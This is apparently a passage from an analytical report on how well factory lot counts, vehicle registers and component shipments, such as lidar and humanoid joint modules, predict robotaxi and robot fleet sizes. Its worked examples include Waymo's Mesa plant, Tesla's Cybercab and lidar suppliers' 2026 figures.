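BCG's inputs are hard to reconcile with its forecast. Its base scenario has 350,000 robotaxis in the United States in 2035, 850,000 in China and 120,000 in Europe. An operator that adds 300 cars a year to a city has 3,000 there after ten years. At that rate, reaching 350,000 would take one operator in each of about 117 American cities, or three in each of 40, all running from the start of 2026. BCG expects expansion to speed up, so the forecast may still be right, but most of the 350,000 would then depend on future acceleration rather than the measured pace.

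The measured pace may even be too high. Waymo added about 1,400 cars in the year to November 2026, or roughly 100 for each city it serves, though it had only recently begun service in several of them.

### When "it's only a scenario" is a fair defence

Analysts can reply that these figures were scenarios to help a carmaker or an investor decide whether to take part, not predictions. RethinkX made a similar point in 2024, noting that its numbers were uncertain and depended on assumptions about how intensively robotaxis would be used and how much they would cost. The cost assumption is closer to the main problem than the usage assumption, because the 95% share relied on very cheap rides.

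Analysts' projections can be useful to a reader who wants to know whether robotaxis could ever be a large industry, since a projection can be right about that and still be wrong by decades about the date. BCG and McKinsey also publish ranges with their assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with one input can change it and recalculate.

A market's long-run potential does not excuse a forecast that gives the wrong year when readers need the right one. IHS Markit published its forecast of 51,000 sales in 2021 three years ahead, for companies that plan factories and parts orders, and long-run potential could not make it useful to them. Delay also makes the market worth less to investors. At a 10% annual discount rate, a market that arrives ten years late is worth about 39% of the original estimate.

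A set of scenarios should also include one in which growth continues at its current rate. The fleet of Waymo, the largest American operator, grew by 46% in the year to November 2026. If the world's 6,500 robotaxis multiplied at that rate, there would be just under 300,000 at the end of 2035, less than half of BCG's lowest figure. Some operators are growing faster than Waymo, and new factories could raise the rate, so the low scenarios may still turn out to be right. But every vehicle projection in the table requires the industry to grow faster for a decade than Waymo did in the past year.

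## Counting converted vehicles at the factory, and why some stay parked

Most of the vehicles Waymo will add in the next few months already exist. During 2026, many of them have been parked outdoors beside its conversion plant in Mesa, Arizona, where a hobbyist photographs them from the air every month. Outsiders can observe few other robotaxi companies' vehicles this directly between factory and road, so Mesa is a good place to test whether a count of converted vehicles predicts fleet size.

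### The plant in Mesa

Waymo and Magna opened the plant in October 2024 to replace a smaller one in Detroit. Forbes (2025) described a 239,000-square-foot building without the conveyor belts or metal stamping of a normal car factory. Cars arrive with plastic covers over the sensor openings that the carmaker has already cut. Dozens of workers remove the covers, bumpers and other outer parts, then install the wiring, the computers, a sensor unit at each corner and the roof unit that holds the main lidar. In May 2025 they did all this by hand on a single line.

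At that time the plant finished "several" cars a day. Kent Yu, Waymo's head of vehicle manufacturing, told Forbes that the plant would need the capacity to make tens of thousands a year, and Waymo planned to add an automated assembly line to get there. A year later, Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) still described the plant as scaling "toward" that capacity. Even 20,000 a year, the lowest reading of "tens of thousands", would be about 80 cars every working day.

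### What the August count found

A Reddit user called jjricks_ counts the vehicles on the lot each month by marking up an aerial photograph. The count in early June 2026 was roughly 500 Ojai vans. *953 Waymo Ojai robotaxis counted at Arizona factory, 684 ready to deploy* (Alvarez, 2026) relayed the August count of 953, of which 684 were converted and 269 were awaiting conversion. The lot also held 12 finished Hyundai IONIQ 5s, the next model Waymo plans to use.

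CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) puts the base vehicle at about $78,000 after the tariff and the self-driving hardware at roughly $25,000, not counting installation. At those prices, the 684 finished vans cost about $70 million. That gives Waymo a reason not to leave them parked for long, although the sum is small beside the $5 billion it borrowed in September.

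Electrek's *Waymo has nearly 1,000 robotaxis waiting at its Arizona factory* (2026) argued that because 72% of the vans were converted, the plant was keeping pace with deliveries from China and neither supply nor conversion was the bottleneck. This is probably right, but the percentage is poor evidence for it. A plant that converted only 72 of every 100 arriving vans would have the same share if no finished vans left, and its backlog of unconverted vans would grow every month.

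Little's law is a better way to interpret these counts. If vans pass through both queues at the same steady rate, the size of each queue is proportional to the time a van spends in it. The ratio of 684 to 269 then means that a van waits about two and a half times as long after conversion as before it. This estimate is rough because the lot nearly doubled in two months that summer, so vans were arriving faster than they were leaving.

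How fast were they leaving? CleanTechnica reported more than 2,600 deliveries between January and mid-August, or about 350 a month. The lot gained about 450 vans in a little over two months, or about 210 a month. If every van went through that lot, about 140 left each month:

```
vans arriving                about 350 a month
minus growth of the lot      about 210 a month
= vans leaving               about 140 a month
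```

That is close to the 100 to 130 a month by which Waymo's driverless fleet was growing, but the agreement may be partly luck, because a second calculation casts doubt on the assumption behind it. Zeekr had shipped more than 3,200 vans since 2024. The lot held 953 of them, less than a third, and AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) put the number in commercial service at about 300. Of the other 1,950 or so, some must have been at sea, in port, inside the plant or on the road with test staff. Others may have been at depots, or at storage sites that nobody photographs.

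These figures also give a range for the plant's output. By mid-August it had converted at least 984 vans, the 684 on the lot plus the 300 in service. It can't have converted more than about 2,930, which is every van shipped except the 269 still waiting at Mesa. If it did nearly all that work in 2026 and also finished the last few hundred Jaguars, it completed between 210 and 480 vehicles a month. A plant making 20,000 a year would complete about 1,670 a month, so Mesa was working at less than a third of the lowest capacity consistent with Waymo's phrase.

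### What happened in the autumn

The August count seems to be the last one the trade press reported, so testing how well it predicts deployment requires evidence from later stages of deployment. The table lists the Mesa counts with the later sightings of Ojais.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Ojais |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Mesa lot | about 500 |
| Mid-August | Mesa lot | 953, of which 684 converted |
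| 19 August | In commercial service | about 300 |
| 21 August | A San Francisco depot | about half of the vehicles there |
| 7 October | A San Francisco depot | 102 of 200 vehicles |
| Mid-November | Able to drive alone, nationwide | 617 to 788 (estimate) |
| 17 November | Texas register | 447 |

The national estimate comes from subtracting Jaguars from the November recall count. Waymo had 3,871 of them in May and about 3,700 in August, according to press figures:

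```
driverless fleet, November             4,488
minus Jaguars                          3,700 to 3,871
= sixth-generation vehicles            617 to 788
minus Ojais in service in August       about 300
= added in just under three months     317 to 488
```

Waymo therefore put into service only half to three quarters as many Ojais as it had parked, already finished, on one lot in August, and it converted more vans in the meantime. At that pace, 113 to 174 a month, it would take four to six months to put all 684 into service. That is far longer than the half hour Waymo advertised for Phoenix between a vehicle leaving the factory and picking up its first passenger.

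The wait may have been longer or shorter than the calculation shows. The figure of 300 covers vans carrying the public, while the recall count includes any vehicle able to drive without a person. If more than 300 Ojais could already do so in August, Waymo added fewer than calculated and the wait was longer. But Waymo may have retired more Jaguars than the press figures suggest, in which case it added more Ojais and the wait was shorter. For all 684 vans to have entered service by mid-November, it would have had to withdraw about 370 Jaguars since May, which is possible but more than twice the number those figures imply.

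For the fleet as a whole, the count predicted growth less accurately than the recent trend did. Interpolating between the April and November recalls, the driverless fleet grew by about 310 vehicles in the three months after the August tally. Assuming all 684 finished vans would join the fleet in that time would have given more than twice that growth, while extending the previous winter's pace of 130 vehicles a month would have given about 390. The count did correctly indicate that a shortage of vans would not hold Waymo back.

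In May The Next Web's *Waymo's new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reported a plan to have thousands of Ojais on the road by the end of 2026. To reach even 2,000 from the November estimate, Waymo would have to add at least 750 a month, more than four times the fastest pace consistent with the autumn figures. Waymo will very probably miss the target because it is moving cars from the lot to the street too slowly, though the imports and the number of cars in the lot made the plan look feasible in August.

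#### Depots and the Texas list

The depot sightings show where some of the vans went. Two days after Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco on August 21st, 2026*, judged that about half the vehicles at the depot were Ojais. Seven weeks later the share was 51%. Nationwide, the sixth generation made up only 14% to 18% of the driverless fleet in November.

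San Francisco was one of the first cities to get the new van, which explains some of the difference. A depot count, like a lot count, also includes only vehicles that are parked at the time, and Herger filmed the October one at about 2:30 in the afternoon. If Ojais spent more of the day parked than Jaguars, they would make up a larger share of the vehicles at the depot than of those on the street.

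The 447 Ojais on the Texas register were probably not all in service either. Waymo's announcements from May to October named six cities for the Ojai, none of them in Texas. The register doesn't give a car's location, so some could have been on the lot in Mesa.

### Why finished vans wait

The most visible obstacle in August was a permit. The California Public Utilities Commission must approve paid driverless rides in the state, and it cleared the Ojai on 14 August, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). Until then, the vans could carry riders in California only for free. Alvarez published the count of 684 finished vans one day before the decision, so the stock of finished vans was probably near its peak when it was counted.

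The autumn figures suggest that the lot emptied slowly after the approval, so the permit was not the only limit. A forecaster who knew about the pending application could reasonably have expected it to empty soon. The same decision let Waymo extend paid service across parts of 18 California counties, but the company moved into the new territory in steps. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a burst of expansion in late October, more than ten weeks after the approval, in Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area as well as Nashville and Orlando.

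A vehicle that looks finished from the air can still be waiting for its software to be validated. In July Waymo (2026) was still driving its IONIQ 5s with a specialist on board to validate the system in the new car. The 12 on the Mesa lot a month later were physically complete, but they could not have carried passengers without that specialist. Even a modest change to a model already in service seems to require its own round of testing. In October Waymo (2026) introduced a silver version of the Ojai with a new interior, which was then "hitting the road for testing" and due to carry riders within weeks. An aerial photograph can't show which finished vans are ready to carry riders, except perhaps by their colour.

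A new vehicle also needs people to support it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data, that Waymo's remote team helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about 1,760 times a day. The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. If the rate stays there, a fleet that drives twice as far needs about twice as much remote help, whether or not the cars are carrying anyone. Waymo would have to hire more remote workers before the vans go out, or have each worker handle more cars.

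Depots and charging are harder to assess from outside. Each additional electric van needs a place to park and time at a charger. The 200 vehicles that Herger saw one afternoon were about a sixth of Bloomberg's estimate of the San Francisco fleet, but they could have been charging, waiting for a cleaner or not needed for rides at that hour, so the sighting doesn't show whether the depot was short of space.

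#### Riders as a limit

Waymo may also have had as many cars in California as it could use. Hubbard reported that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. Cars with no ride assigned drove 50% more miles. The share of all miles with nobody aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%.

Hubbard offers three explanations: the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been moving cars to prepare for new territory, or the halt to its freeway service that summer may have left the cars badly placed. Rides recovered strongly in September after freeways reopened, which favours the third explanation for at least part of the change. Any of the three would have given Waymo less reason to put more vans on the road in August. Its cars were already driving nearly half their miles empty, so it would have gained little from adding 684 more to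 the same streets.

How well a lot count forecasts deployment depends on why the vans are parked, which aerial images don't show. A van waiting for a permit will probably enter service soon after the permit arrives, but one waiting for riders may sit there until the company opens another city or withdraws an older car.

### Tesla's Cybercab on the register and on the road

Tesla's Cybercab needs no conversion, so the closest substitute for counting vehicles in a lot is the Texas register. For a few months in 2026, the register was also a rough measure of the factory's output. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) quoted Tesla engineering executive Lars Moravy as saying in October that all the Cybercabs built in Texas were going to the company's own robotaxi fleet.

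Tesla had 45 Cybercabs on the register on 1 September, days before public rides began in Austin, and 1,107 on 26 November. The total grew by an average of about 12 a day, or 375 a month. Tesla may have built them more slowly than this if it had a stock before September, or faster if it has finished cars that it hasn't registered.

The link between factory output and the number of cars on the register is about to weaken. Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software, with deliveries from December, IT之家 reported. Cars for private use need no state authorization, so they may never appear on the register. Once deliveries begin, production could speed up while additions to the register slow down.

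Riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 cars by the end of November, or fewer than half, as Hale noted. Most of the gap may be due to timing rather than to Tesla leaving cars parked. Tesla had 573 Cybercabs registered until 17 November and added the other 534 over the next nine days, including 285 on 26 November, so riders had little chance to come across the new cars before the end of the month.

```
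registered by 26 November             1,107
logged by riders                        518
not logged                              589
registered since 17 November            534
```

If nearly all the logged cars were among the older 573, riders had seen about nine in ten of them. A delay of a couple of weeks between registration and first sighting would then explain the gap. But riders may instead have logged many of the new cars and missed many of the old ones, which would mean that some of the old ones had stood unused since October. A second tally after a few weeks without new registrations would show which explanation is right.

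Neither number measures the fleet in service. The register lists cars that Tesla wants to be able to run without a driver, anywhere in Texas. The riders' log is cumulative, so it still includes a car that carried one passenger in September and has been parked ever since. Riders also can't log trips in a city where the service is closed to them. By mid-November the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin, although a video had shown more than 50 of them parked in Dallas.

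When Tesla's fleet was tiny, the company registered cars as it used them, so the register was a good count of the cars in service. InsideEVs (2026) described about 30 cars running without a monitor in Austin and 12 more split between Dallas and Houston, almost exactly matching the 42 that Tesla had registered in May. By November, Tesla was registering cars in batches well before most could have carried passengers, so the register had become an indicator of the future fleet.

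### Giving the Cybertruck line to the Cybercab

Revell (2026) reported in *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year* that Tesla will end Cybertruck production by mid-2027 to make more Cybercabs. IT之家 gives late summer as the deadline. Converting the line adds no vehicles until Tesla has replaced the equipment and started production.

Tesla needed 46 days to strip out the Model S and Model X line at Fremont, which suggests how long the first of those steps takes. If it works as quickly in Texas, the space will be empty between mid-August and early November 2027, and Tesla will then have to install the new line. A forecast of the Tesla fleet at the end of 2027 should therefore give the extra line almost no weight. The line matters only for 2028 and later, and by then the new building near Berlin will be close to its planned opening.

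Tesla may not need the space for its robotaxi service. Registrations of 375 a month come to about 4,500 a year, whereas the old Fremont line could make 100,000 a year. Treating the second line as a sign that the robotaxi fleet will soon jump assumes that production limits the fleet now, and the Cybercabs waiting in Dallas are evidence against that. Private sales better explain the plan, since they would need the volume. Tesla would at least be giving up whatever the Cybertruck would have earned, which is some evidence that it means what it says.

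### Zoox and the rules on steering wheels

Zoox, which Amazon owns, also builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. When Zoox opened its factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025, it said the plant could eventually make 10,000 vehicles a year. The company's visible fleet is far smaller. The Texas register listed 35 Zoox vehicles in May 2026, some of which may have been test cars.

For most of its history, Zoox faced a legal limit well below its factory's capacity. Like GM's Origin, its vehicle needed an exemption from federal safety standards, and the law capped exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. A fleet forecast based on the factory's nameplate capacity would have been too high by a factor of four, even if the regulator had granted an exemption at once and riders had filled every car. The July 2026 rule change that cleared the way for the Cybercab eased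 this limit, which made the factory's actual output more useful to track.

The company with the most finished vehicles isn't always the one with a permit to charge for rides. In early September, Herger filmed Zoox robotaxis in Las Vegas that were already licensed for commercial service there (*Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas*, 2026). He also saw Waymo still testing in the city with a safety driver, although it had hundreds of finished vans at Mesa, a few hours' drive away. A forecast based on factory counts would have put Waymo far ahead in Las Vegas when only Zoox could charge for rides there.

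### The freeway ban

Factory counts can miss regulatory orders and recalls. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Days later, the company filed the two safety recalls that supplied the November fleet count (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Neither the order nor the recalls changed the number of vans at Mesa, on the register or at the depots, so a count of every vehicle Waymo owned the day before the order would have given no warning.

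An earlier interruption shows roughly how much such an order reduces rides. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and resumed at the end of July. According to Hubbard, its Californian rides peaked at 330,400 a week in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged about 288,000 in July and August. By interpolation, the national fleet grew by about 9% between late April and the start of August. If California's share of the fleet stayed the same, each car was giving about a fifth fewer rides by the end of that period.

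Rides then jumped 24% in September, to about 357,000 a week, though the fleet had not grown nearly that much. Waymo already had the vehicles it needed but had lacked enough places to drive them and enough people who wanted rides there.

The freeway halt also overlapped with the growth of the Mesa lot, where the number of Ojais rose from about 500 to 953 between early June and August. The wait for California's permit is probably the main reason, but lower demand also gave Waymo less need to hurry. A growing stock of finished vehicles can therefore result from problems in the service rather than preparation for a larger fleet. If the November ban lasts, the lot will probably fill up again, and photographs of it would not be good evidence that the fleet is about to expand.

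Nobody could have predicted the November order from public data, but an interruption of that kind was not surprising. The Next Web reported that Waymo also suspended operations in five cities in May, after a software patch failed to keep its cars out of standing water. Together with the two freeway restrictions, that makes three serious interruptions in eleven months. A forecast of rides or revenue for any coming quarter should allow for another. A forecast of fleet size needs a smaller allowance because Waymo kept adding cars throughout, although an event like the one that ended Cruise's service can take a whole fleet off the road.

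### How far to trust the counts

The first weakness of the Mesa tally is the counting itself. In the same month as the hobbyist's 953, CleanTechnica reported that about 500 Ojais had been seen at Waymo's Arizona facility and AutoTechInsight gave "over 500", both based on Forbes. Forbes most likely used the June tally or saw only part of the site, but a forecaster who read only one of those two articles could have started from about half the hobbyist's count. The hobbyist's figure is better because it comes with a photograph that other people can check.

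Import records have the same problem once other outlets repeat them. CleanTechnica says 2,600 vans had already been delivered in 2026, whereas Internet Info Agency's *Waymo Buys Zeekr EVs at Scale for U.S. Autonomous Operations* (2026) gives 2,600 as the volume planned for the whole year. AutoTechInsight agrees with CleanTechnica, so the Chinese report probably garbled the figure. It adds that the shipping documents don't name Waymo as the recipient. Analysts infer that Waymo is the buyer because Zeekr has no other known American partner. That inference is sound today, but it would fail if Zeekr found a second customer in the United States.

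Counting parked vans is easier than determining their status. The tally treats a van as finished if its sensors are visibly in place. Alvarez called the 684 vans "seemingly cleared for deployment", and Electrek dropped the "seemingly" and called them ready to deploy. Neither could know whether a given van had passed its final checks, was waiting for a permit or had a fault. Tracking number plates would also help here, since a van still on the lot after three monthly counts is probably stuck.

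Companies also know that people are counting. Waymo could park its vans under a roof or send them to another site. There is no sign that it does this to avoid being counted, but nobody could locate about 1,950 of its vans in August, which shows how easily a large stock can escape notice. Tesla has a stronger motive to influence its count, because news outlets report each change in its lead over Waymo, and an easier method, because it can edit its own entries on the Texas register for free. It added its first batch of 200 Cybercabs a week after it had first passed Waymo and then lost the lead again. The timing also fits its planned launch in Dallas, so it doesn't prove that Tesla was trying to regain the lead, but forecasters should be wary of any total that a company can raise by filing a form.

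When the same person counts the same place in the same way each month, part of the error cancels out in the change between counts. An observer who always misses the vans inside the building will still get the change roughly right, even though every total is too low. The rise from about 500 to 953 was therefore better evidence for forecasting than either number alone. It would have been better still if the June tally had separated converted vans from those still waiting for conversion.

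## Sensors, batteries and robot parts as indicators

Sensors and motors are made before the robotaxis and robots that use them, so counting parts could give earlier warning than counting vans on a lot. Some suppliers also publish quarterly shipments, so forecasters don't have to rely on hobbyists' photographs. Lidar has the best public record of any robotaxi part.

A lidar sends out laser light and times the reflection. Light travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after that long has bounced off something 150 metres away. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. *LiDAR Sensors for ADAS and AD* (Debray, 2019) also describes lidars that measure an object's speed directly by comparing the frequencies of the outgoing and returning light.

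### What the two largest suppliers ship

The Chinese companies Hesai and RoboSense report lidar shipments separately for driver assistance (features that help a human driver) and robotics. The 2025 figures below come from Hesai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* and RoboSense's results published in March (RoboSense, 2026). The 2026 figures come from Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and RoboSense's November release (RoboSense, 2026).

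| Period | Company | Driver assistance | Robotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hesai | 1,381,133 | 239,273 | 1,620,406 |
| 2025 | RoboSense | about 609,000 | about 303,000 | about 912,000 |
| January to September 2026 | Hesai | 1,477,400 | 352,271 | 1,829,671 |
| January to September 2026 | RoboSense | about 866,900 | about 427,800 | about 1,294,700 |

Neither company's headline figures separate out robotaxis. Hesai counts them under robotics, together with delivery vans, lawn mowers, humanoids and four-legged robots.

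### Could a lidar shortage hold back robotaxis?

At four lidars to an Ojai van, Waymo would need 40,000 of them for 10,000 vans, along with 130,000 cameras and 60,000 radars. Hesai and RoboSense together shipped about 3.12 million lidars in the first nine months of 2026:

```
lidars for 10,000 Ojais          10,000 × 4          = 40,000
combined output per day          3,124,000 ÷ 273     ≈ 11,400
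days of output needed            40,000 ÷ 11,400     ≈ 3.5
```

Waymo would need even less at its current pace. It added about 1,400 vehicles in the year to November 2026. If all of them had been Ojais, they would have used 5,600 lidars at four each, or half a day's output from the two suppliers. In November RoboSense opened an automated production line in Shenzhen with a nameplate capacity of 500,000 lidars a year, enough to equip 10,000 vans a month.

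The comparison somewhat overstates the supply available for robotaxis, because they need better lidars than family cars do and a factory can't quickly switch from making one kind to the other. One high-end model could therefore run short while millions of cheaper units ship.

It is also hypothetical, because Waymo doesn't depend on these two companies. Waymo says its lidar uses its own chips and optics, with core components designed and built in California. Only Waymo's own lidar output could limit its fleet in this way, and Waymo doesn't publish that figure. Tesla's cars use no lidar at all. In 2020, Yole Développement's *Sensors Are At the Heart Of the Robotic Mobility Disruption* quoted Elon Musk calling the technology "a fool's errand" for cars. The public shipment figures therefore leave out the two largest American fleets.

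### Could lidar shipments reveal robotaxi numbers?

Hesai's *Lidar Industry Enters Mass Adoption Phase* lists the Chinese operators Baidu Apollo, Pony.ai, WeRide and Didi among the company's robotaxi customers, along with Zoox and Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks. The market research firm Yole put Hesai's share of the robotaxi lidar market at 61% in a 2025 report and at 62% for the year 2025. Those figures probably count only lidars sold by suppliers, because Waymo makes its own and runs about half of the world's robotaxis.

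A market share can't be converted into a number of cars without a total, and Hesai's robotics category is too broad to provide that total. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide reported about 3,100 robotaxis. Even if all of them had been new in 2025 and had carried ten Hesai lidars each, they would have used about 31,000 lidars, or 13% of Hesai's robotics shipments. The real share must be lower because many of the cars were older.

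Lawn mowers are a much larger market. Hesai reported a backlog of more than 10 million mower lidars ordered by Dreame, MOVA and others. Mower demand may also explain why RoboSense's robotics shipments vary so much. The company sold 221,200 robotics lidars in the last quarter of 2025, then 185,500, 97,100 and 145,200 in the next three quarters, according to its results releases and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Mower makers presumably buy parts in winter for machines they sell in spring. A forecaster who used these figures to track robotaxi production would have concluded that it halved in the spring of 2026, when Waymo's fleet was growing by at least 100 cars a month.

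By contrast, the annual figures overstate fleet growth. Combined robotics shipments in the first nine months of 2026 were 3.2 times those of a year earlier, while Waymo's fleet grew by 46% in the year to November. Even Pony.ai's target for 2026 implied slower growth than that of shipments.

Driver-assistance lidar shipments depend on car sales. Hesai's finance chief told analysts in November that its shipments had been held back because several carmakers cut their 2026 sales targets, according to 刘 (2026) in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. Any fixed ratio of sensors to cars also goes out of date when the design changes. Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* describes a Li Auto family car that can carry up to four Hesai lidars, as many as Waymo's Ojai, so shipments can rise without any more vehicles. By contrast, Alvarez reported that the Ojai has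 over 40% fewer sensors than its predecessor.

#### Revisions and missed forecasts

Companies revise supplier counts, even ones that look exact. In October, IT之家's *速腾聚创第三季度激光雷达总销量 59.56 万台同比增长 220.9%，创单季历史新高* (2026) reported RoboSense's figure of 595,600 lidars sold in the third quarter. The company's November results lowered this to 575,500. All of the 20,100 reduction was in lidars for driver assistance, and it was small relative to that business. But at four lidars per van, 20,100 lidars would equip about 5,000 Ojais, more than Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

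RoboSense and Hesai will very probably miss their 2026 sales forecasts, even though suppliers see their customers' orders. In March 2026 RoboSense's chief executive forecast sales of 800,000 to 1 million robot lidars for the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's RoboSense, Hesai Ride Robot Boom as Lidar Sales Shift Beyond Cars*. The company had sold 427,800 by the end of September, so it would need to sell at least 372,000 in the last quarter, 1.7 times as many as in its best quarter so far. Hesai forecast at the start of the year that it would sell 3 to 3.5 million lidars of all kinds. It would need to sell at least 1.17 million in the last quarter, after selling 730,000 in the third. The companies' error in forecasting their own sales nine months ahead is larger than the error from extending the trend of Waymo's fleet.

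### What sensor analysts forecast for robotaxis

Yole has forecast the sensor business for self-driving vehicles since 2018, when the industry made a few hundred of these vehicles a year. It expected production to reach 3.1 million a year by 2032, according to Electro Optics' *Sensors for autonomous vehicles to become 'industries of their own'*. The dates for several of its nearer-term targets have now arrived.

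| Published | Quantity | For | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | lidar sales for robotic vehicles | 2022 | $1.6 billion | at most about $170 million, two years later | more than 9 |
| 2019 | lidar sales for robotic vehicles | 2024 | $2.8 billion | at most about $170 million | more than 16 |
| 2020 | lidar sales for robotic vehicles | 2024 | $0.4 billion | at most about $170 million | more than 2 |
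| 2019 | robotic vehicles built | 2025 | 194,000 | at most 6,500 | 30 or more |

The 2018 figure comes from the press release in Image Sensors World's *Yole on Automotive Sensing* (2018). The 2024 outcome comes from a later Yole Group publication, *China Takes the Lead in Automotive LiDAR*. It valued the 2024 automotive lidar market at $859 million and put passenger cars at more than four times robotaxis, so robotaxis made up less than a fifth. If that total leaves out the lidars Waymo makes for itself, the outcome is slightly too low. But Waymo added only about 800 to 1,000 cars in 2024, far too few to explain a gap of billions of dollars.

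The last row understates the forecast's error, because 6,500 is Berg Insight's count of all the robotaxis in the world at the end of 2025, whatever year they were built. Debray's production forecasts for 2021 to 2025 add up to 553,000 vehicles, 85 times Berg's count, and all of them would still have been running if each lasted the five years he assumed.

Component specialists did no better than IHS did with car sales because they assumed a number of vehicles and multiplied it by the lidar in each one, rather than counting components. Debray's slide is based on about 186,000 self-driving cars, trucks and aircraft being built in 2024. Dividing $2.8 billion by that number gives roughly $15,000 of lidar per vehicle, which is not an absurd price. But the vehicle number came from a roll-out "scenario", so any error in it carried over to the sensor forecast.

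In 2020 Yole cut its forecast for 2032 from 3.1 million vehicles a year to 400,000. The new forecast started from the few thousand vehicles built in 2019 and assumed growth of 51% a year. Working back from 400,000 at that rate gives about 22,000 vehicles built in 2025, still more than three times as many as existed. But the error had fallen by about nine tenths, mostly because the new forecast started from a count of actual production.

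Debray's 2019 forecast was right that cars with driver assistance would account for most lidar shipments. ChinaEVHome's *Hesai Leads Global ADAS LiDAR Shipments as China Suppliers Take 95% Share* (2026), citing Yole's data, reports that suppliers delivered 3.7 million lidars for passenger cars in 2025. An investor who bought lidar companies because of robotaxis could therefore have been right about lidar even if they were wrong about robotaxis.

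### Battery packs

Tesla's robotaxis need batteries but not lidar. In July 2026 Tesla named battery pack capacity as the main limit on how many vehicles it could build in the near term. Only Tesla is in a position to know what limits its production, so its statement should be better evidence than a supplier's total.

The statement about battery packs was of little use for forecasting the Cybercab because it concerned all of Tesla's vehicles. Tesla delivered about 141,000 vehicles a month in late 2025. Cybercab registrations in Texas rose by about 375 a month in the autumn of 2026, equal to less than 0.3% of those deliveries. If Cybercabs and other models could share packs, Tesla could have supplied the Cybercab by giving up a few hours of other production a month. Pack supply would then limit how many cars Tesla sells but have almost no effect on its robotaxi fleet.

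If the Cybercab instead uses packs from a separate line, that line could limit production even at a few hundred cars a month. The public evidence doesn't rule this out. Registrations stayed flat for about three weeks and then nearly doubled in nine days, which a delivery of packs or a planned launch could explain equally well. Tesla gave no number of packs, so a forecaster could infer from the July statement that output would grow more slowly than demand, but not whether Texas would have 200 Cybercabs or 2,000 by the end of November.

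### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid needs more specialised parts than a robotaxi, whose maker can start from an ordinary car. Most of a humanoid's cost is in its actuators. A typical rotary actuator (also called a joint module) contains an electric motor, a precision reducer, which is a set of gears, and control electronics. Some joints, often in the legs, need a strong straight-line push instead. Makers can produce this with a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by small threaded rollers that converts rotation into linear motion. A dexterous hand, which has several separately driven fingers, contains many small actuators. Nearly all of these motors rely on rare-earth magnets, which give them a lot of force for their weight.

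Some of these parts are more specific to humanoids than others. Magnets also go into electric cars, wind turbines and headphones, so total magnet sales would be almost useless for estimating robot production, although a magnet shortage could stop a robot factory. Reducers are also common in industrial robot arms. Finished hands and small joint modules are the most specific to humanoids.

#### Joint modules from the lidar companies

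Hesai began delivering joint modules in volume in the second quarter of 2026 and reports the count alongside its lidar figures. It shipped 23,405 in the third quarter, 97% more than in the second, bringing the total to 35,295. Hesai says these modules typically make up more than half the cost of a humanoid's parts, which gives robot makers a reason not to stockpile them.

How many robots does that represent? The answer depends on the number of driven joints, which varies by design. Suppose, as a deliberately low figure, that a humanoid has 20. The roughly 22,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of 2026 would have needed 440,000 joint modules:

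```
modules needed            22,000 × 20           = 440,000
Hesai's total to June     35,295 − 23,405       = 11,890
Hesai's share             11,890 ÷ 440,000      ≈ 3%
```

The other 97% came from other suppliers or from robot makers, such as Unitree, that build their own.

Hesai's modules also went mostly to one customer, the robot company Sharpa, which 刘 says is still the largest buyer. Sharpa uses them in a dexterous hand, the W02, and a robot, the D01. The first modules were for hands, and modules for whole bodies entered mass production later. If a hand takes 20 modules, all 35,295 would be enough for about 1,760 hands. Those hands could be on finished robots, in laboratories or in Sharpa's stock, so the doubling in one quarter is good evidence that Sharpa was building more but weak evidence about humanoids in general.

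Hesai expects shipments in six figures in 2027. The low end of that range, 100,000 a year, is 8,300 a month, only 7% above the third-quarter average of 7,800, and Hesai already has capacity for 10,000 a month. The company could nearly meet its 2027 forecast by continuing at its current rate, which makes the forecast more believable than the lidar outlook but weak evidence about whether the humanoid business will grow rapidly.

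RoboSense is at an earlier stage. In August it reported initial "procurement demand" for tens of thousands of joint modules and planned to start volume delivery in the last quarter of 2026. "Demand" implies less commitment than "order", and as with Waymo's "up to" 62,000 minivans, such figures may commit a buyer to little.

#### Sensors for humanoids

Lidar is an even weaker guide to humanoids than to robotaxis. Hesai works with more than 50 companies that build humanoids or similar robots, and Unitree fitted a Hesai lidar to every humanoid it sent to China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2026. But about 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of that year, while Hesai and RoboSense shipped 543,000 robotics lidars. Even if every humanoid had carried one lidar, humanoids would have accounted for about 4% of those shipments.

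RoboSense's newer product for robots is a camera that records colour and depth together. Humanoid makers can use it as a robot's eyes, but RoboSense also sells it to companies that record people doing tasks to train robots. A rise in sales could therefore come from more robots or more recording sessions. The recordings may eventually lead to better robots, but nobody can yet estimate when.

### When a part is informative

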